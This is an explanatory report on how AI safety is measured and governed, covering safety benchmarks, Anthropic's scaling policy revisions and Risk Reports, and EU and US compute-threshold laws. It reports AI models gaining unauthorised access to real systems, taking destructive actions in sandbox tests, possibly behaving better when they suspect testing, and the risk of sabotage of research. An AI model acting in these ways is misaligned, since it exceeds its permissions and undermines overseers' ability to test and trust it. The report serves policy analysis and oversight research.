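Much safety research has no score to guide it, so someone has to decide which of two proposals is worth months of work before either has produced a result. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this kind of judgement in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking models to choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score 60% or better on 92 pairs only about 4% of the time, so the model probably had some judgement, but picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more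 likely. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with three newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

This contrast makes it difficult to write a good milestone. A legislature would want a list of measurable failures because officials can check each item, but automated researchers can also work through such a list fastest. If a law eased restrictions once developers had halved the rates of ten listed failures, they might meet that target within a year without anyone getting much better at deciding which failures belong on the list. The law could still be useful if it eased only the restrictions that exist because of those ten failures, but meeting the target would be a poor reason to ease a general restriction on more capable models.

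### Safetywashing

Developers can also reach a milestone without any separate work on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection. Its title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as safety gains.

The researchers collected many language models' scores on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge. They combined these into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. They then calculated how closely models' scores on each safety benchmark followed their capability scores.

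Scores on several safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A model that knows more tends to do better on it, whether or not its developer has worked on honesty. Other safety measures were weakly or negatively correlated with capability. More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards, and they knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

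A safety benchmark whose scores rise with capability may still reflect a real benefit, since users are better off with fewer false answers. But the same growth in capability may increase other dangers. If a government promised to relax its oversight when models reached 90% on TruthfulQA, it would be promising to relax it as models became more powerful. Ren and colleagues recommended that researchers report how closely each safety benchmark correlates with capability and concentrate on problems that greater capability does not solve by itself.

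Later results suggest that some important measures pass this check. The UK institute's 2025 trends report found little relation between a model's capability and the difficulty of defeating its safeguards, which depended more on how much effort the developer put into them. The sandbox results also don't look like a simple by-product of capability. Haiku 5.5 belongs to Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, yet its rate of misaligned use was a small fraction of Mythos 5's. In TASTE, the newer models did no better than the older ones.

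Passing the check doesn't make a measure sufficient. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored better than its predecessors on nearly every safety measure, and its rate of destructive actions was 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier. According to *Overview*, a summary of the model's system card, Anthropic still judged that it posed the greatest alignment risk of any model the company had made, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. In a simple model, expected harm is the number of opportunities multiplied by the rate of misbehaviour and the average damage per failure. The fall from 39% to 3.1% divides the rate by about 12.6. If the newer model had ten times as many users and each failure did twice as much damage, expected harm would still rise by more than half.

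Measures of safety can also move in opposite directions. Opus 5.5 did almost as well as Mythos 5.2 in the sandbox evaluation, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that, of the models tested as agents, it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate and helped with legitimate security tasks at the highest. A law that tracked only sandbox behaviour would have counted Opus 5.5 as a success despite its low refusal rate.

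### What a measure needs before a law can depend on it

A measure used in law has to predict what happens outside the test, much as a drug regulator wants to know whether patients whose tumours shrink also live longer. For sandbox behaviour, an obvious check is whether models with lower test rates also cause fewer incidents in ordinary use. That requires a reliable count of incidents, which Anthropic's experience shows is hard to get.

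In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The official count had risen by a third because more transcripts were searched, without any new misbehaviour. A regulator that relied on such counts would need to estimate how many incidents a search typically misses, perhaps by planting known examples and checking how many it finds.

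Test scores also need a published error estimate that covers more than sampling error. A few sentences of instructions changed scores by 23 to 26 points, much more than the sampling error in Siren. The estimate should also allow for the possible effect of test awareness until someone measures it. Researchers could do that by suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness and running the scenarios again, or by copying real tasks so closely that the model cannot distinguish the test from work.

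Someone other than the developer should take the measurements. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, though it also engaged outside testers. But an outside tester whose hardest tasks are too easy for a model still has to trust the developer for part of the answer. When METR (2026) examined Mythos 5 before release, it used 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It judged that the model was roughly on trend, relying partly on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

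The tester must also decide in advance what each result will mean. A version of Mythos 5.1 with its harmlessness training removed scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds on planning covert influence campaigns. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed too easy to separate strong models and used simulated people as targets. Those are good scientific reasons for doubt, but a developer that can declare a test inconclusive after seeing the score still decides for itself whether a threshold has been crossed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, makes a related complaint about the biological tests of Mythos 5.2. He agrees with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the next threshold, but asks what higher number would have crossed it.

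Finally, a measure has to stay reliable when developers train their models to do well on it. Anthropic runs Siren on new models before release and uses the results to decide what to fix. This is sensible, but it will gradually make Siren a worse guide to behaviour that Anthropic hasn't tested. An outside body could keep its own scenarios secret and replace them every round, running last year's models on the new scenarios as well so that years can be compared. If a developer's models improved on its own test but barely changed on the secret one, the regulator would know that the developer's test overstated the improvement.

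None of the 2026 measures meets all of these conditions. The time experts need to defeat safeguards comes closest, since an outside body measures it and the result is direct evidence about misuse. It could already support a modest rule, such as a requirement to strengthen safeguards that the institute's experts defeat in under a day. The sandbox rate could support a duty to publish results and investigate a sudden rise, because a false alarm would do little harm. Using the same 3.1% to lift a restriction would be much riskier while nobody knows how Mythos 5.2 behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

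## Anthropic's scaling policy: from a promised pause to published goals

A developer can tie its own conduct to safety measurements without waiting for legislation. Anthropic has tried to do so since September 2023 under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first framework of its kind from an AI company, and has revised the policy eight times. The early versions paired sharp capability thresholds with a promise to pause. The current version relies mostly on public goals and on reports in which the company assesses its own risks.

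### Safety levels and a conditional pause

Anthropic (2023) limited the first version of its scaling policy to catastrophic risks. It defined these as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. The company grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was stricter than ASL-2 and covered more capable models, such as those that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic said it would pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards for the next capability level in place before its models reached that level.

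The levels formed a graduated trigger on paper, but Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) recalled that it had wanted the policy to get staff to finish safeguards faster, by making launches depend on them, and to encourage rivals to copy it. It had also wanted to use threshold crossings as evidence to persuade governments to act.

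The promise to pause had an exception. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points to a clause in the original policy that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Yet Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, and many readers thought this commitment was binding.

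### Tests that could not locate the thresholds

Anthropic gave up its numerical safety margin first. The original policy expressed the margin in effective compute, which multiplies growth in computing power by growth in the efficiency of training methods. Tests were supposed to show that a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute short of the threshold, which required predicting what a larger model that nobody had yet trained could do. In October 2024, the company conceded in an update log it still maintains (Anthropic, 2026) that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and it replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates.

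The same revision weakened a threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. In 2023 Anthropic had said this ability would call for stricter safeguards, but in 2024 it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that would only prompt more testing and faster preparation. The company explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned about the threat, and now thought the ability, at the level first considered, did not justify ASL-3. It may well have been right, but outsiders could not easily tell whether it was correcting a mistake or backing away from a commitment.

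The biological threshold caused a different problem. By May 2025 Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, which put the company in Karnofsky's grey zone. It activated ASL-3 as a precaution and also supported a large laboratory trial to measure the risk. The results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

This was also the policy's clearest success. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic built better classifiers for blocking dangerous requests, and it found the whole standard manageable. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many departments to cooperate, including people who had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. He is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

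Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it had to meet it. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective on 14 May 2025, no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main biological danger came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a widely shared trick for bypassing the safeguards was more likely to cause this than an employee stealing the weights. The argument is reasonable, and Karnofsky thinks stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. But a regulator would not normally let a company rewrite a standard days or weeks before being inspected against it.

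A third threshold required Anthropic to write a detailed case about the risks of misaligned models once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model rather than rely on those assessments alone. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

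### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year. The next capability levels seemed to require protecting the model weights from government-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach those levels within two years, and he saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something close to it. In a report, the RAND research institute described its most demanding security level as "currently not possible".

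Anthropic ran the tests, interpreted them and would have faced the consequences of a bad result. Karnofsky describes feeling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He does not think the company made unreasonable calls, but he believed the rules were distorting its assessment of risk. French firms near 50 employees can avoid a costly threshold by hiring fewer people, but a developer that tests its own models can avoid one more easily by interpreting the evidence in its own favor.

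Anthropic could have addressed this by giving the judgement to somebody else. Karnofsky instead dropped the promise to pause, because he also thought that a pause would do little good. He expected some rivals to see it as an opportunity to get ahead, and the public to treat it as a false alarm as long as the evidence remained ambiguous. GovAI disagrees about the public, arguing that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have spurred others to act. No developer had yet paused on such grounds, so neither side had an example to test this against.

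The better-supported part of Karnofsky's argument is that people get more done when a target is within reach. Staff worked urgently towards ASL-3, which was difficult but possible, while the goals for ASL-4 were so remote that the only options seemed to be long shots and ordinary incremental work. He compares this to running five kilometres, where a runner does better chasing a personal record than the world record. But ASL-3 was itself a threshold with a pause attached, so its success is evidence for thresholds that a company can meet, not specifically for replacing thresholds with goals.

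### The parts of version 3.0

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For models with enough access and autonomy to sabotage important work, it promises mainly to report on their abilities and behaviour and how it monitors them. It promises to pursue its own safety goals if AI systems begin to automate research on a large scale.

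The industry-wide recommendations are much more demanding. At each threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not significantly raise the chance of catastrophe. For the most capable models, that would probably require security against the strongest attackers, roughly at RAND's Level 4. Anthropic previously treated this level of security as its own future obligation, but now says it cannot promise it alone, because careful developers that slow down could lose influence to careless ones.

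Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay in two cases. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will match their precautions, again delaying if necessary. Neither promise applies when several close rivals are racing and some have weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for rewriting the policy.

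Two kinds of document now serve much of the pause's intended purpose. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from Anthropic's public models and from internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. They must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify proceeding. If that justification relies largely on rivals being just as dangerous, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board.

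The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists dated goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic describes the goals as ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments. It promises to grade itself openly and says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because it cannot meet it.

### What happened to the Roadmap's goals

By 19 October 2026, Anthropic had closed all five goals listed in its *Previous goals* archive, which preserves their original wording. Anthropic counted four as completed and retired the fifth.

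| Goal set in February 2026 | Target | Outcome | What the goal measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic had begun two by 2 April | Activity |
| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Anthropic finished it on 29 March | A document |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Anthropic counted a framework dated June 2026 | A document |
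| Uphold Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Anthropic met it in part, then retired it | Mostly activity |
| Build an automated attacker that matches human testers | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic finished on 6 October 2026 | A result compared with a benchmark |

The first two goals show that completing a goal can mean little. Anthropic could meet the April security goal by choosing two projects and starting work on them, even if neither ever made a model harder to steal. It could meet the data goal by writing a report that the public would not see. It had promised to follow that report with either a new public goal or an announcement that it would not set one, and in May it announced that it would not. Neither of the first two goals was much of a test, and Anthropic had said in advance that it was highly confident of meeting both.

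Anthropic replaced the April security goal with more specific ones. The first was to plan a small research environment with extreme security, including an inventory of the necessary parts and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. Ten days before the 15 May deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September and put the staff on broader security improvements, which it thought would do more good. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal. It had built prototype environments and an inventory, but had not focused on comparable physical security. The second goal was to develop a way to prove that a model's output came from a particular set of weights, so that the company could detect a tampered or substituted model. Anthropic built a working prototype and, in the process, found one rare, harmless fault in its systems.

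Anthropic did much better on its attack-testing goal. It pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards, and it wanted an internal method that could match all of them together. Its automated system attempted the same eight questions that human contestants had tried against three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. Across the 24 pairings of question and classifier, it beat the best human submission in 23 and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the humans took weeks or months.

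This goal had a benchmark, and Anthropic had said beforehand that it was only moderately confident of meeting it, so it could have failed. But the company assessed the result itself, and the improvement was to the test. A stronger attacker helps Anthropic find holes sooner, but the result does not show how many holes remain or how quickly engineers close them.

The goal about Claude's constitution, the public statement of how the model should behave, ended less clearly. Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data and rewards for conflicts with the constitution. The check found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and Anthropic stopped doing it routinely. The check may have been redundant, or it may not have been sensitive enough. Mistakes in training did occur. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* says the company's August disclosures included having trained directly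 on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had tested its alignment arguments against deliberately misaligned models less than it had intended. When it retired the constitution goal, it had not yet set a new one for alignment, apart from keeping the public constitution up to date.

Three of the February goals remain open, along with two newer ones on policy. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants a system that investigates attacks with little or no human help, and central records of all critical AI development, which AI can search for signs of theft or sabotage. By 1 July 2027, it wants to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. The company thinks AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. If AI does so that early, the main security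 goal is due several months too late. Anthropic would now have to explain that gap, which could have required a pause under the old policy.

A policy goal due on 15 January 2027 is even easier to meet, because Anthropic can publish either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or its reasons for not publishing one.

### Thresholds that moved after February

Anthropic kept revising its thresholds as well as its goals. Version 3.0 had defined the threshold for automated research as the ability to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Readers could not tell whether this meant doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which may speed up progress by much less. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic chose the first meaning.

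Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective on 8 July, a model can cross the threshold in either of two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or the pace of progress could double, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. In the policy's example of doubling, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so a company would have to achieve two years' growth, roughly 81-fold (9 × 9), in one year.

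The July revision also settled how to treat AI that only offsets a slowdown in human research. Suppose that progress by human researchers falls to half its old rate because the easy discoveries are gone, and that AI tools double it again. Overall progress is then unchanged, so this would not count as crossing the threshold through faster progress, even though half of the progress depends on AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, whereas it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway improvement. This reasoning is coherent, but a company in this position would already rely heavily on AI to design its next models, and that reliance carries a risk of sabotage even if progress does not accelerate.

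Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic had been watching for models that could significantly help moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now asks whether a model can stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that it ignores other ways a model could help.

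More broadly, he expects developers to reword a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and he thinks they should honour it even then, "because that is what commitments are for". Anthropic published a technical reason for each change, and some of the old wording was unclear. But dropping the entry-level researcher threshold, choosing the stricter reading of "progress" and excluding the awkward case all removed situations that the earlier wording might have covered.

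These definitions matter because both promises to delay still depend on the automated-research threshold, as does the only external review of Risk Reports that Anthropic must obtain without being asked. That review is required when a report covers a model past the threshold and omits so much that outsiders could not judge its conclusions. Some of the pressure that Karnofsky described therefore remains. Version 3.4 mentions adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements as a possible remedy, but does not adopt any.

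### What the Risk Reports disclosed

The strongest evidence in favour of the new approach is that Anthropic has published unflattering conclusions about itself. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The company also revealed an internal system, Model 2, that seemed more powerful than its best public model. Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of this system, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

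The August report disclosed that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for eleven months of exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Keeping such protections in place was one of the few commitments Anthropic had made regardless of what its rivals did. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of Risk Reports, wrote that he had been wrong, since the company was revealing alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

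Karnofsky had predicted that honesty would become easier once a bad finding no longer forced a shutdown. The August report fits that prediction but does not prove it, because the cybersecurity incidents were already public and would have been hard to leave out. The drawback of no longer forcing a shutdown is that moving from "very low" to "low" did not by itself oblige Anthropic to do anything.

Outside checking has gone further than the policy requires. METR reviewed the sections on automated research in both the February and August reports. For the second review it saw a private version of the report and extensive other data, though Anthropic could remove confidential information from what METR published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought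 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Such a disagreement is useful to outsiders, but METR cannot overrule Anthropic. In April, version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not use this power for the August report. Version 3.4 weakened an internal check. Anthropic had promised to show the full report to all employees with ordinary clearance, but it now promises to show it to at least 200 people and give the rest a version with a few passages removed.

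### GovAI's verdict and the problem of trust

GovAI analysts Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund began with a rather negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They worried that Anthropic was now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that publishing a concerning report would attract far less attention than breaking a promise to pause. They also objected that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out.

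Williams and Freund changed their minds when they compared the new policy with the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept its promise and paused, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise but used the exit clause, it would have been tempted to argue that it was adding little to the danger even when it was adding a lot. Williams and Freund preferred a company that admits what it will not do, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They concluded that the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the new policy and whether other developers copied its transparency or only its weaker promises.

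They also suggested promises that Anthropic could still have made alone, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals, or requiring board approval before it releases any model above a certain capability. These promises would replace one large, doubtful consequence with smaller ones that were certain to follow. A company would have much less reason to deny crossing a threshold if it then only had to seek board approval.

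Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He argues that the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one, which leaves almost no meaningful commitments about which models it will release. GovAI reports that some people now doubt Anthropic will keep its new promises because it dropped the old one. This loss of trust is hard to measure, but it could matter a great deal to a policy that depends on outsiders believing the company's reports.

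The doubts were public by November. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a statement about the company's risk-taking that appeared the day before the company's stock-market launch and gathered more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks's organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement, so their account is not neutral.

### Other developers and the release pause of November 2026

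GovAI counts eleven other companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but similar frameworks can cover different dangers. Axios reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking. GovAI notes that the company used to list hacking as a capability under assessment but removed it in version 3.0 without explanation. A model with Astra's abilities might therefore meet a threshold at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, although Anthropic could still choose to hold it back.

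Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must defend the safety of their models and which arguments are good enough, and that governments agree on common standards of evidence. To set common thresholds, those third parties could start from an agreed level of acceptable harm and work back to the capabilities that would cause more harm than that, as Koessler and colleagues proposed for individual companies. The grey zone would remain, but no developer would be the only judge of its own position in it.

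In November 2026 Anthropic took steps that its revised policy had seemed to make less likely. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* story, reports that the company announced it had activated part of the policy. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

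On 2 December Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy, so it had not needed to rewrite the policy to pause general release. Since April the policy has stated that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit. The pause is evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never hold back a product after dropping its promise to pause. But a pause in general release is narrower than the pause in development and deployment that the company described in 2023. Anthropic had already decided in August not to release Model 2, but its own staff were using that model heavily for coding and generating data.

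## AI laws: compute thresholds, conditional start dates and orders without a stated trigger

Anthropic has rewritten its own thresholds several times. A legislature can prevent that by putting a threshold into law, as the EU, California, New York and Illinois have each done for frontier AI. Their laws apply to developers with large training runs or large revenues, and none of the duties in them starts or ends because of progress on safety. A 2025 EU proposal came closest to such a condition, but it covered a different kind of AI and lawmakers rejected it. In June 2026, the US government forced two models off the market without publishing any threshold beforehand.

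### The EU's line at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test the models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began in August 2025. The Next Web reported a year later that the European Commission, the EU's executive, could now fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

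These duties are meant for models with "high-impact capabilities". Because capabilities are hard to measure, the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) calls this an initial threshold for capturing the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies made at the time. Compute also gives earlier notice than a capability test, which has to wait until the model exists. Legislators valued this early notice, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's reasoning.

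The threshold is binary, but a provider can argue for an exception. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue at the same time that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the duties apply if the Commission finds its arguments too weak.

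The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* include the model's number of parameters and the quality or size of its training data. A developer that stops at 9.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, as some French firms stop at 49 employees, therefore cannot be sure of avoiding designation. Once a model is designated, its provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must then give new reasons.

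Providers contesting the presumption have to base their case on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). On that reading, a developer might lose its duties if a huge training run produced a mediocre model, but the developer of a very capable model would keep all of them whatever safety milestones it reached. This is defensible because the duties are largely about testing and reporting, and a regulator needs that evidence before it can believe the safeguards work.

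The EU does use steps in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as one way for providers to show compliance. Developers that sign the safety chapter define risk tiers for each kind of danger, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. They define the tiers mainly by capability, make them measurable, and include at least one the model has not reached. They must also explain which safeguards they expect to need at each tier, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable.

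This resembles Anthropic's early safety levels, except that an outside authority can question the developer's choices. Each developer still picks its own tiers, and signing is optional. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a package of proposed amendments to the AI Act, would end the Commission's power to extend such codes to the whole industry.

### Three American state laws

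California first tried to regulate frontier models with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, ten times the EU's threshold. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), its requirements included a plan for preventing disasters that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. Critics objected that as computing became cheaper, the bill would cover more and more ordinary models. Legislators responded by adding a second condition, a training cost of at least $100 million.

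Newsom asked a group of academics and policy researchers for advice on what to do next. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advised lawmakers to decide what a rule is for before choosing measures to fit, such as compute or the number of people who use a model. They also wanted lawmakers to be able to update a threshold's value and to replace the measure itself if it stopped working.

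The case for combining measures is that each one misses something. Compute is known early but is a poor guide to how people will use a model. The number of users is a better guide to possible harm, but nobody knows it until after release. A weak model with a billion users may spread more bad medical advice than a strong one with a thousand, but the strong one may be more useful to a terrorist.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets two levels of duties based on a developer's size, measured by compute and revenue. A developer that has trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a safety framework and follow it.

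*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (by the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the laws that followed in New York and Illinois.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs, unless they rebut the presumption, and of other models the Commission designates | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect models from theft | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
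| California SB 53 | Developers above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish model reports and safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

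A crude threshold does less damage when the duties it triggers are light. If a harmless model crosses 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, its developer has to publish an unnecessary report, whereas if the law required a pause, the developer could lose a product.

SB 53's light duties also reflect its purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on the law's first year, presents the law as a way out of the evidence dilemma. Companies know the most about their own models, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which the state gains the means to check. Legislators can then write stricter rules with better information. On this view, the law should start well before anyone reaches a safety milestone, because its reports will help show which milestones matter.

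Illinois went further by requiring external audits, which Bengio and colleagues had found were not yet standardised. The state set a start date rather than making the duty depend on someone developing a method, which gives auditors about a year and a half from the signing of the law. A fixed date creates paying customers for audits and may speed up work on a method. But if nobody has a good method by 2028, developers will have to buy poor audits, which may reassure the public more than they should.

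### How efficiency erodes a compute threshold

Suppose that better training methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that initially takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs would take 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>2</sup>, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, after two years and about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> after three. A model with that capability would just reach California's threshold if trained at the start. One trained two years later would be far below that threshold and only slightly above the EU's, and one trained after three years would be below both.

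Whether legislators should keep lowering the threshold depends on its purpose. To track a fixed level of capability, the EU's threshold would have to fall from 10<sup>25</sup> to about 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs in two years. To capture only the most advanced models, it would have to rise with the size of the largest training runs. If those runs grew threefold a year, the threshold would have to reach 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs over the same period, 81 times the level needed to track capability.

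Lowering the compute threshold over time suits dangers that stay the same as technology improves. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon remains dangerous when a stronger model appears, unless society has prepared in the meantime. Raising the threshold keeps the number of regulated models manageable and suits dangers that nobody has encountered before. The AI Act allows either. The Commission must amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", taking account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. In the text that applied on 27 July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, the threshold was still 10<sup>25</sup>.

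Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a better compute threshold would solve the problem, because training compute is becoming a worse proxy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more computing power for this. A threshold on training compute does not count that extra power. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

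Training compute is also hard to count. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text from much of the internet, used to take about 99% of it. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported in 2025 that industry observers put the share for later stages at 10% to 20%. If a developer uses 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs for pretraining and later stages make up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.13 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs, which is over California's threshold only if the later stages count.

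SB 53 settles that case by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but other cases are harder. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or sell a model that keeps learning from its users. Someone has to decide how much of the computing in each case counts as training. Two states could decide differently, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to prefer a method of counting that keeps it below.

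### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies than individual models. They point to American banking and insurance, where products change quickly and much of the law applies to the firm that sells them. A frontier AI law could cover any developer that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier, so the regulator could draw up a short list from company accounts.

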